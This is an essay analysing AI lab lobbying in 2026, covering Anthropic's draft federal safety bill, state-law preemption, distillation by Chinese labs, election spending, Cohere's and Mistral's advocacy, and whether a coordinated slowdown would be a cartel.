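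The draft would make the Commerce Department the regulator. The largest labs would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days, and pay outside evaluators to check their models every 180 days. The draft kept the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, and added a $500 million revenue threshold for the upper of its two tiers.

That computing threshold is low enough for a fairly small company to cross. A modern AI chip that performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need roughly 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, the final training run would cost about $14 million, not counting salaries and failed attempts. Fine-tuning also counts towards the total, which may worry companies that adapt large models made by others. The revenue test therefore provides most of the protection startups have from the heavier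 duties.

Evaluations would take the largest share of revenue from companies just above the revenue threshold. If two evaluations a year cost $10 million in total, a lab with sales of $500 million would spend 2% of its revenue on them, while Alder, the invented lab with sales of $20 billion, would spend 0.05%. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern, but spending 2% of revenue is unlikely to drive any lab out of the market. The evaluations wouldn't necessarily delay a launch either, because they are scheduled by date rather than by release. A lab that wanted to slow its rivals would benefit much more from a compulsory test before every release.

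### What it would take to block a model

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

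Commerce would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to issue the order, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), and would also have to consider the order's harm to the developer, its users and the public.

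A 45-day suspension would be more than twice as long as Fable 5's suspension in June, but a rival would find it much harder to bring about. Fable went offline about a day after Amazon's warning. Under the draft, the government would first have to show a judge that the jailbreak could soon lead to mass casualties or enormous damage. If Anthropic's tests were right and older models could find the same flaws, the government's case would almost certainly have failed.

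The draft could therefore protect every large lab from competitors' private complaints, and Anthropic had more reason than most to want that. Hashim thought the draft was clearly the work of a company that had suffered under a capricious government and wanted to protect itself.

It isn't clear how complete the protection would be. Stanciuc reported that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, officials could treat another model as they treated Fable, without going to court first.

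### The objection that it was too weak

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in the House in July. Both require outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Under the draft, a lab could choose and pay its evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

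Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This is a serious objection because a lab that dislikes a strict evaluator can hire another one next time. Accountants face a similar temptation when the companies they audit pay them, but they need a licence and can lose it.

Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode whose criticism Amodei had also answered that month, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that under the draft, the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

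Hashim also objected that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter, even though Anthropic itself expects the field to change very rapidly. He did think the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates its own development.

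Cimino replied within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said the law should guard against its abuse, but he agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the figures of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law and that it was probably time to look at them again. He called the section on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

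Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because some AI disasters can't be undone. He argued that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, with a quick appeal to a court. He pointed out that the government had already done this to Fable, but without a proper procedure. His proposal would protect the public better if officials are right about the danger. But it would also give a competitor's complaint far more force, since the model would be off sale before anyone had tested the claim.

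### Why a weak bill doesn't fit the accusation

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. A company with that plan would want evaluators to be licensed, because licensing limits their number and tends to keep their prices high. It would also want compulsory tests before each release and a regulator who could add requirements later. The draft included none of these. If evaluators competed on price, a struggling competitor could comply almost as cheaply as Anthropic.

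A lab planning to tighten the rules later would be unlikely to write a bill that stopped the regulator from tightening them, which weakens any argument from Sacks that the draft was only a first step. He has a stronger argument about smaller companies and independent developers. He warned that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, and a computing threshold set at a tenth of California's does bring more of them within the law's definitions.

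A simpler commercial motive fits the draft better. Anthropic may have wanted a law that confirmed its reputation for safety, cost it little, and kept officials from switching off its products. That motive would be self-interested, but it wouldn't require harming OpenAI or Google, which would get the same protection.

Amodei has since distanced himself from the text, saying in December that his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document, that the language on preemption was too broad, and that he hadn't read it. If so, the draft is poor evidence of what Amodei planned. But the company gave it to lawmakers as an example of what it wanted. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reported that when Politico published the draft, a company spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

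### What Anthropic could gain from overriding state law

Of the draft's sections, the one on state laws would help Anthropic most. It would override frontier safety laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, along with any new state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation. States would keep their laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The FRONTIER Act treats state laws much the same way, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

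With state laws preempted and Commerce unable to raise its standards, the industry's duties would stay where Congress had set them. Hashim expected stronger state laws soon, so even a federal law that added some duties could leave Anthropic with fewer than it would otherwise have had. Preemption would therefore benefit a company that sincerely wants some regulation but prefers to avoid stricter rules.

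Anthropic's competitors would get most of this benefit too. Anthropic would gain an advantage over other labs only if the federal rules matched its existing practice and not theirs. It already publishes risk reports and works with outside evaluators, so a lab that had done neither would have more work to do to comply. The advantage would probably be temporary, because any company the size of these labs can hire evaluators.

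A bill also needs preemption to get through Congress. Cimino said that some members have deep reservations about any AI law that doesn't restrain regulation at the state or federal level. The House draft of June 2026, on which the FRONTIER Act is based, would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but said its preemption did more harm than the rest did good. The bill that critics held up as a model for Anthropic therefore had a similar fault.

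Anthropic's position on preemption has been fairly consistent in principle. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) said that a federal law would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but that AI would keep advancing before the federal government acted. Its June framework says Congress should override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework. The draft didn't meet that condition because it left out the standards for evaluators that the framework had called for.

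The labs are easier to compare at the state level, where they took sides on actual bills. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to look for catastrophic risks and publish the findings, every four months according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, or every six according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The state's attorney general could sue companies that failed to comply. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without the evaluations or the penalties.

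OpenAI's own federal proposal, published that June, relied on what it called "reverse federalism". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes this as turning recent and pending state laws into a national standard. Such a standard would let OpenAI accept rules it already expected to follow, without having to follow several versions of them.

| Proposal | Main duties | Who is covered | Who pays for checks | How it could delay a competitor |
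|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Tests, risk reports, security, independent review | Models above 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The developer | The government could block a dangerous model |
| Anthropic's draft bill, September 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, evaluation every 180 days | The same computing line, with a $500 million revenue test for the upper tier | The developer | A court could suspend a model, for 45 days at first |
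| Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported | Independent tests every four or six months, public findings | Large developers | The developer | Mainly by taking up staff time |

None of these proposals had delayed a frontier model by early December. The Massachusetts bill would have put the heaviest routine duties on Anthropic as well as its main competitors. Anthropic's support for that bill is hard to reconcile with the draft it circulated in September, which would have overridden such a law. Perhaps Anthropic wanted strict state laws to press Congress to act. It may also simply have made different compromises with different legislators.

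### Distillation and Chinese models

In some of their other requests, the labs name the rivals they are targeting. In March 2025, two months after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and suggested that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese-made models that threatened privacy and security. In the same document, OpenAI asked for relief from US states' AI laws.

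The proposed ban had no size threshold and involved no tests. It would have burdened Chinese developers and the customers who had to replace their models. OpenAI argued that DeepSeek was a security risk because Chinese law could force it to hand over users' data. That is a good reason for caution about DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, but a weaker reason to ban the open-weight version, which an American company can run on its own computers without sending DeepSeek anything.

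The White House didn't adopt the ban. Its plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models instead, and OpenAI released two of its own the next month. R1 was already on sale and free to download when OpenAI made its request, so the request didn't affect R1's release date.

Anthropic has concentrated on distillation. In February 2026 it accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps explain why Anthropic had trouble stopping the practice and wanted the government's help.

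Anthropic's requests have varied in scope. The June framework would require labs to set up channels for reporting distillation to a government agency, which would also give every large lab an official way to complain about a competitor. Anthropic has also argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Chip controls could delay a Chinese model more directly than any of the other measures, because a lab without enough chips can't train it on time. But the controls also have many supporters who don't sell AI models, so it is hard to attribute their effects to Anthropic.

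OpenAI has also warned against distillation, but has been more careful about open-weight models. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and that OpenAI wanted a national framework for evaluating new models. The company hadn't explained how open models would fit into that framework. Constantin reported that OpenAI and Google signed the July letter against restricting open weights, and that Anthropic declined to. OpenAI could sign the letter and still want action against distillation, and signing left Anthropic to take most of the criticism.

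### Security and commerce

Amodei argues on security grounds that a developer can't recall published weights, cut off a dangerous user or repair a faulty safeguard. Users can also train the safeguards away. Supporters of open models agree that developers lose control, but consider this an advantage because no company can then decide who uses the technology. Researchers depend on that freedom, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

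Sacks and other critics reply that closed labs want to get rid of cheap competition. Anthropic and OpenAI do have a commercial interest in doing so, because free models limit what they can charge.

Both arguments are sound, so the scope of a proposed rule is a better guide to its purpose than the reasons its sponsors give. Three different problems come up in this debate:

- Distillation is a complaint about how a developer built a model. It justifies action against the companies responsible, whether they publish their weights or sell access.
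- Loss of control is a danger of any sufficiently capable open-weight model. A rule against it would have to cover American developers too, including OpenAI.
- Chinese influence is a reason to keep certain models out of government offices or power stations, and perhaps to inspect them for hidden faults.

A general ban on Chinese open-weight models would be poorly targeted. It would punish developers that hadn't distilled anything and leave equally dangerous American models alone. It would also be least effective against the people who cause the most concern, since a criminal can keep a downloaded copy or get one from abroad. A bank or software company would obey the law and have to buy something else, possibly Claude, so the ban would do more for American labs' sales than for security. Its supporters could reasonably answer that it would also reduce Chinese labs' income and slow their next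 models, but a lab that gives its weights away already earns little from many of its American users.

A capability limit on all open-weight models, wherever they come from, would fit the security argument much better. It would still benefit Anthropic, which sells only closed models, but it would also have a purpose that didn't depend on Anthropic's profits. It would burden Meta or OpenAI if they wanted to release a powerful open model.

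US officials were moving towards tougher treatment of Chinese models that summer. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called distillation a form of intellectual property theft, and Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models. Advocates of open models feared that action against distillation would spread to models made without it. The testing framework that the White House showed companies in August exempted open-weight models, so Anthropic's warnings had not yet led to a delay for those models under the framework.

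Even a successful ban would only partly affect release dates. Moonshot could still publish a new model in Beijing on the planned day, and people elsewhere could download it, but American companies would face an indefinite delay.

### Money for elections

A lab that can't persuade current legislators can try to help elect different ones. The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, assembled about $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates in the 2026 midterm elections. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

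Anthropic has reportedly given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit advocacy group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Super PACs have to name their donors in public filings, but Public First Action generally doesn't, so the best evidence of Anthropic's contributions comes from company statements and press reports. Anthropic gave the money as a company, whereas Brockman gave as an individual, so his gift is better evidence of his own politics than of any decision by OpenAI.

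The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan on 23 June 2026. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law. By the week before the vote, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

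Anthropic was once more critical of Bores's law. In 2025 Jack Clark, its head of policy, complained that an earlier version could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, and that this was a real risk to smaller companies. Bores called such criticism misleading, because the bill covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for a final training run. Even if Clark was wrong about the bill, a lab that wanted to burden startups would have had no reason to raise that objection.

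It is unclear whether Leading the Future caused Bores's loss, since his supporters had outspent it and voters had other candidates and issues to consider. If its $7.6 million did make the difference, it kept one supporter of regulation out of a House with 435 members. His defeat did not repeal the RAISE Act, which was already law.

Leading the Future's campaign may also have discouraged other politicians from regulating AI, as Bores warned it would. At $7.6 million each, $100 million would pay for 13 such campaigns, and a state legislator considering a safety bill could easily imagine being the next target. But the threat can't have been very effective that summer, because Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, after the primary, and Massachusetts legislators were still considering two safety bills late that month.

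No known release date changed because of this spending. The government took Fable offline 11 days before the primary, but it used existing powers, and none of the accounts of that decision mention the race. If Bores had also won in November, he would not have taken his seat until January 2027, and any law he supported would have taken much longer to delay a model.

Donations to a sitting president could work faster. An AFP report carried by TechCentral.ie listed Altman and Brockman among Donald Trump's biggest donors. In June, his officials treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, though OpenAI had also been more cooperative. The donations didn't stop the same officials from restricting GPT-5.6.

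## What smaller developers say, seek and gain

People arguing about regulation usually describe smaller AI developers as its possible victims. David Sacks says the rules Anthropic wants would hurt them, and Anthropic answers that the revenue thresholds in those rules would exempt them. But these companies also lobby governments, criticise larger labs and look for customers when a larger lab gets into political trouble. Cohere and Mistral are two of the most active. *Cohere and Mistral see the upside* (Hemmadi, 2025) called them surprise beneficiaries of American attempts to dominate AI.

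### Cohere's case against the large labs

On 13 September 2026 Cohere published *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay by its chief executive, Aidan Gomez. He accused a handful of Silicon Valley companies of using fear to obtain exceptions to competition law, so that they could write safety standards for the whole world and decide how fast the technology advances. He called this "a cartel by any other name". Gomez said AI needs guardrails, and that cyberattacks were getting cheaper faster than defences were improving. He objected to who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect.

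The large labs had given him some grounds for it. At the G7 summit in June, AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight work with the companies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Two days after Gomez's essay, AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three labs were planning a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers.

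Gomez supported his charge with two historical examples. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided that its capital rules would rely on bond ratings from three agencies, and it never published criteria for how another agency could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, and the agencies later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities that nearly brought down the world economy.

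The SEC had recognised four more agencies in the meantime, but they all disappeared in mergers. It recognised several others before the crash of 2008, but that didn't prevent the bad ratings. The way the agencies earned their money therefore probably did more harm than the shortage of competitors. That is a good argument against letting labs pay for their own evaluations, whether or not Cohere helps to write the standards.

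His other example was a 1985 European antitrust waiver for carmakers, who had argued that cars were so complex and dangerous that manufacturers should control who could sell and service them. The example shows that an industry can use safety to justify commercial control. But it is a weaker precedent for a cartel, because the waiver covered agreements between each carmaker and its own dealers, whereas the large AI labs want to coordinate with one another.

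Others without Cohere's commercial interest have made the same accusation. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said that the AI giants wanted "cartel-like policy" (Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026). The Trump administration described the labs' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Cohere prompted either of them.

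### What Cohere would prefer

In the essay's subtitle, Gomez calls for "Evidenced Standards, Not A Cartel". He wants the rules to be based on scientific evidence and more companies to help write them. He said much the same to The Canadian Press in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). Cohere would benefit from helping to write the rules, but so would any other company that the large labs had left out, and the public might benefit too.

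Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR*, a profile for investors, put Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $150 million. At that size, Cohere would have escaped the heavier duties in Anthropic's draft bill, which applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A voluntary standard may be a greater danger to Cohere. Banks and defence ministries like suppliers with certificates, and if they began asking for one designed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a legal exemption wouldn't help Cohere win their contracts.

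Cohere might gain from the slowdown Gomez opposes. If the largest labs agreed to develop AI more slowly and Cohere didn't join them, it would have time to catch up, just as a pause in 2023 would have helped Musk's new company. A company that cared only about catching up would keep quiet. Gomez's opposition is some evidence that he believes what he says, or that he fears the standards more than he values the extra time.

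Gomez held similar views before the large labs asked for any waiver. In June 2023 he dismissed debates about human extinction as an "absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*). Three months later he told Axios (2023) that companies selling AI to businesses, as Cohere does, needed different rules from those selling it to consumers. He has been consistent, but he hasn't left a record of his views from before he had a company to protect, unlike Dario Amodei, who was already working on AI risk in 2016.

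Cohere also defines safety in a way that suits its product. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation, quoted Nick Frosst, another co-founder, as saying that models should follow the preamble (the instructions a customer writes for them) "and that's it". He doesn't think developers should train their own norms into a model. This approach makes sense for a bank that wants a predictable tool and knows its own legal duties. It works badly if the customer is dangerous, because the model will follow a criminal's instructions too.

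### Sovereign AI

Cohere's main selling point is that no foreign company or government can switch its models off. It sends customers the model and the software to run it, which they install in their own data centres, sometimes on computers with no internet connection, so Cohere can't see the data or withdraw the service. The industry calls this "sovereign AI", although Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, points out that the term has no settled meaning. Some people use it to mean keeping data inside a country, and others to mean being able to train a frontier model there.

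Cohere benefited when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The following Monday, Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said on television that the company had received a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses that wanted a wider choice of suppliers. Many governments outside the United States and China had also contacted the company. BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* also reported that Augure, a smaller Toronto company, had noticed a similar increase.

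Neither company gave figures, and enquiries may not lead to sales. Large organisations can take many months to choose a supplier, and Fable was back within three weeks. Pineau also had an incentive to make the interest sound impressive, since reports of high demand can attract more customers.

Even if every enquiry had become a contract, that wouldn't show that Cohere had anything to do with the shutdown. Cohere had been selling this kind of protection for some time, so it was ready to profit from any such event, whoever caused it. In an interview Hemmadi quoted in October 2025, Frosst was already warning that America had shown it was "willing to turn off access to tech".

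Cohere also benefits differently than a frontier competitor does. OpenAI would benefit most while Fable was offline, because customers needed a substitute that week. Cohere's argument is just as strong after Fable's return, even if there is never another shutdown, because customers now know that a government can take a model away.

Gomez used the argument within days. In an article for the G7 leaders, Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, began with the loss of Anthropic's models and proposed three tests of whether a country really controls its AI. They ask whether it can adapt the model and choose when to update it, whether outsiders can reach the data or the system, and whether everything keeps working if a foreign supplier withdraws. The usual ways of buying AI do very differently on these tests:

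| Way of buying AI | Customer controls the model and updates | No outside access | Keeps working if the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model over the internet | No | No | No |
| Closed model that a foreign lab runs in a local data centre | Usually not | No | No |
| Cohere's model on the customer's own computers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own computers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

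The tests are reasonable for a defence ministry, and Cohere's product presumably passes them, since Gomez, its chief executive, proposed them. But free models from other developers, including Chinese ones, can pass them too. Gomez addressed that competition separately, warning that autocratic countries were using subsidised models to spread their influence.

OpenAI also pitches sovereignty to customers. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, defined sovereignty as control over citizens' data and the freedom to adapt a system to local languages and culture, Hemmadi reported. OpenAI can offer both while keeping the model on computers it controls. Lehane's definition doesn't cover who can switch the model off, which matters most to Cohere.

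Cohere's customers aren't completely independent either. The United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to figures Nolan cites from the research group Epoch AI. A data centre in Toronto or Berlin will normally contain American chips. The US government can't easily switch off chips that a customer already owns, but it can refuse export licences for new ones. Gomez accepts that most countries will never own every part of the system. He wants democracies to share the work among allies and "back champions" instead of spreading their money thinly.

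This is a little inconsistent with Gomez's attack on the large labs. In 2023 Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said governments "mustn't preemptively anoint winners", the Press Herald reported. Tan was objecting to rules that only large companies could satisfy, but the phrase also fairly describes a policy of backing champions. Cohere is already such a champion, with $240 million in support from the Canadian government, according to Sacra. In April 2026 it also agreed to buy the German company Aleph Alpha, two months after Canada and Germany announced an alliance on AI. Gomez could correctly reply that subsidising a company is different from letting it write the rules for its competitors, but a government that has funded a company is likely to listen to it when writing those rules.

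### Mistral and the EU's AI Act

Mistral showed in 2023 how much a young company could achieve with government support. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. Mistral was two months old at the time of the vote, in June 2023. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate the products rather than the models themselves.

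Mistral was unusually well connected. Cédric O, one of its advisers and shareholders, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, instead of the binding duties that the European Parliament wanted. Germany had its own company to consider, Aleph Alpha, which also opposed those duties.

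France, Germany and Italy had nearly half of the EU's population. Under the EU's voting rules, governments can block a law if at least four of them, with more than 35% of the population, vote against it. The three therefore needed only one more country, however small. Mistral had persuaded, or at least agreed with, one of the three governments.

Negotiators reached a compromise that December. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to provide technical documents and a summary of its training data, and follow a policy on copyright. Models that pose a "systemic risk" carry further duties, including safety evaluations and reports of serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the figure that Anthropic later put in its draft bill. Open-source developers don't have to produce some of the documents unless their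 model poses a systemic risk.

Mistral got part of what it wanted. The final law was lighter for small and open developers than Parliament's version, but its duties were binding and applied to models as well as products. It is uncertain how much Mistral influenced this outcome, because negotiators had been discussing two tiers of duties before the three governments made their proposal. France also had reasons besides Mistral to resist the stricter version, including a wish to attract AI investment.

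The argument for protecting an independent European company looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Mistral released its best model the same day without publishing the weights. Some members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral's lobbying had served a large American company. The investment was small, and a start-up needs a way to reach customers, so the deal doesn't show that Mistral's earlier arguments were insincere. Still, it gives legislators a reason to hesitate before designing a law around a young company's current business model.

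The campaign didn't obviously change any model's release date. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, almost two years after the argument. If Mistral's lobbying affected release dates at all, it probably brought models to Europe sooner, including those of its American competitors, because lighter duties take less time to meet.

France has continued to help Mistral in more direct ways. Emmanuel Macron has phoned the heads of large French companies to urge them to buy from it. "State marketing is good marketing", Mensch told Hemmadi. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, cited Macron as an example to follow and helped bring about a deal between Cohere and the telephone company Bell.

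### The open letter for open models

In July 2026 smaller developers gained an ally in Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who used his first post on X to share an open letter in favour of open-weight models. The letter began with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, and had more than 50 by that Saturday, when Cohere announced that it had signed. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that nearly every large AI company signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

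The letter was easy for companies with closed models to sign because it didn't call on them to publish anything and it condemned the "misappropriation" of American models, including by distillation. Its signatories wanted governments to deal with misappropriation through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" and to leave open models unrestricted. In reply, Amodei agreed that open weights helped competition but said he wanted a crackdown on large distillation operations.

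Nvidia has an interest in free AI models because they can increase sales of its chips. Suppose that running an AI system costs a hospital $400,000 a year in chips, and a closed lab charges another $300,000 for the model. Three hospitals are willing to pay up to $1 million, $800,000 and $500,000. At a total price of $700,000, the first two buy the system and spend a total of $800,000 on chips. If the model is free, all three buy the system and spend $1.2 million on chips. Economists call such products complements, because a lower price for one increases sales of the other.

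Open models also give Nvidia a wider range of customers. A few very large buyers can bargain hard or design their own chips, as Google and Amazon have done, but the thousands of companies running open models in their own data centres can't.

Small developers have different reasons for wanting the same policy. Cohere published the weights of Command A+, its most powerful model, but it earns most of its money from businesses, and its flagship product is the workplace software North. A free model advertises the company and shows customers that they can keep the model they have. Other small companies build products on models they couldn't afford to train. But free models would hurt a developer that had only a model to sell, just as they hurt Anthropic, so not every small company should want what Huang wants.

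Frosst gave a political reason for signing, writing that without control by its users, AI would be "just another piece of tech oligarchy control". He may well mean it, but several of the companies whose power he criticized also signed the letter.

The letter's effect is especially hard to measure because its supporters were trying to prevent a delay. Less than two weeks after Cohere signed, the White House showed companies its testing framework, which exempted open-weight models. The letter may have had little influence on that exemption, because officials had been working on the framework since early June and had probably written most of it before Huang posted anything. The administration had also officially favoured open models for a year.

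### Whether a small developer has delayed a larger one

The published accounts of the interruptions to Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 don't trace any of them to a complaint from a small developer. The closest case is the dispute over Anthropic's hidden restriction on Fable. Jeremy Howard of the small research group Fast AI was among those who complained, but no release date changed.

Reporters didn't name the companies besides Amazon that contacted officials about Fable, and one could have been a small competitor. Journalists also have more sources inside Amazon or the White House than inside a start-up with 30 employees, so a small company's call to officials could easily go unreported.

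A small developer could find a serious fault in a model. Once the model is on public sale, anyone can look for a jailbreak, and one that works is just as real whoever finds it. Before launch, small companies are at a disadvantage because large organisations usually get access first. They also have trouble reaching officials, because most start-ups don't have regular calls with the White House as Amazon does.

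Allies can make up for this. A minister can raise a company's objection in a meeting that the company can't attend, and a national government can threaten to block a law. Investors and trade groups bring many small companies together, so a politician hears from an industry rather than one disappointed competitor. When President Biden ordered new testing guidelines for AI in 2023, Mensch signed a letter of protest from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, alongside the heads of Shopify and the programming company Replit. Within weeks of the letter, the firm led Mistral's next funding round. Biden kept the order, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

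Smaller developers' allies have their own interests, however. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in many companies, Nvidia wants to sell chips, and France wants a national champion. They are likely to help a small developer avoid regulation of its own models or win a contract, because they benefit too. They have much less reason to use their influence to delay one American model by a few weeks, especially if they also do business with the lab that makes it.

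Cohere needs intermediaries less than most smaller developers do. French Tech Journal's *AI Pioneer Aidan Gomez Warns Democracies Are Losing the AI Race* describes Gomez attending the lunch where G7 leaders met the heads of the AI labs. The year before, Cohere had sent its own recommendations for the White House's AI plan to the White House. Gomez told Nolan that leaders and executives at the summit had largely agreed that democracies should coordinate on standards, but by September he was calling the large labs' version of that idea a cartel. He could have used his access to complain privately about a competitor's model, but his known requests were for contracts, investment and a say in the rules.

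## Is an agreed slowdown a safety measure or a cartel?

In September 2026 the heads of several large labs backed a proposal to jointly slow AI development. Aidan Gomez of Cohere called it a cartel. When competitors agree to hold back a product, their customers usually pay more or wait longer for something better, so the law treats these agreements harshly. Supporters think the wait is worth it because researchers need time to learn how to control the models. An agreement could also change more release dates than one rival's warning or lawsuit, since it would apply to every lab that joined.

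### Why labs that want to slow down may keep racing

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented labs, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows both labs' scores for each outcome, with Alder's first.

| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Alder races | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

Both labs would rather slow down together and score 6 each than race and score 4 each. But if Birch slows down, Alder scores 8 by racing instead of 6, and if Birch races, Alder scores 4 by racing instead of 1. The same is true for Birch, so both labs race, even if they have promised to slow down, unless somebody can punish a lab that breaks its promise.

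The answer changes if the labs are more frightened of the technology. Suppose a lab that races alone scores only 5, because a disaster would hurt it too. Alder now prefers to slow down if Birch does, but it still doesn't want to slow down alone. If p is the chance that Birch slows, Alder should slow when:

1 + 5p > 4 + p

This means p has to be above 75%. Labs in this position need good evidence about each other, but they don't need anyone to punish them. A lab can't easily get that evidence from outside, and Gan points out that a lab would improve its chances of winning by secretly speeding up while the others kept to a common pace.

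David Sacks has asked why labs need the government's permission to slow down. This is harder to answer if their leaders are as worried as they say, because worried labs might manage with inspections and public commitments. If labs mainly want to win, it would take a law to make them slow down.

### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, makes it illegal for separate companies to agree to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices or restrict output, without asking whether they did any good. Lawyers call these naked restraints. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which means weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it.

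An agreement to improve AI more slowly looks a lot like a restriction on output, because customers get fewer improvements for their money. In a similar case in 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on the question, but officials clearly thought that an agreement to slow technical progress could harm competition.

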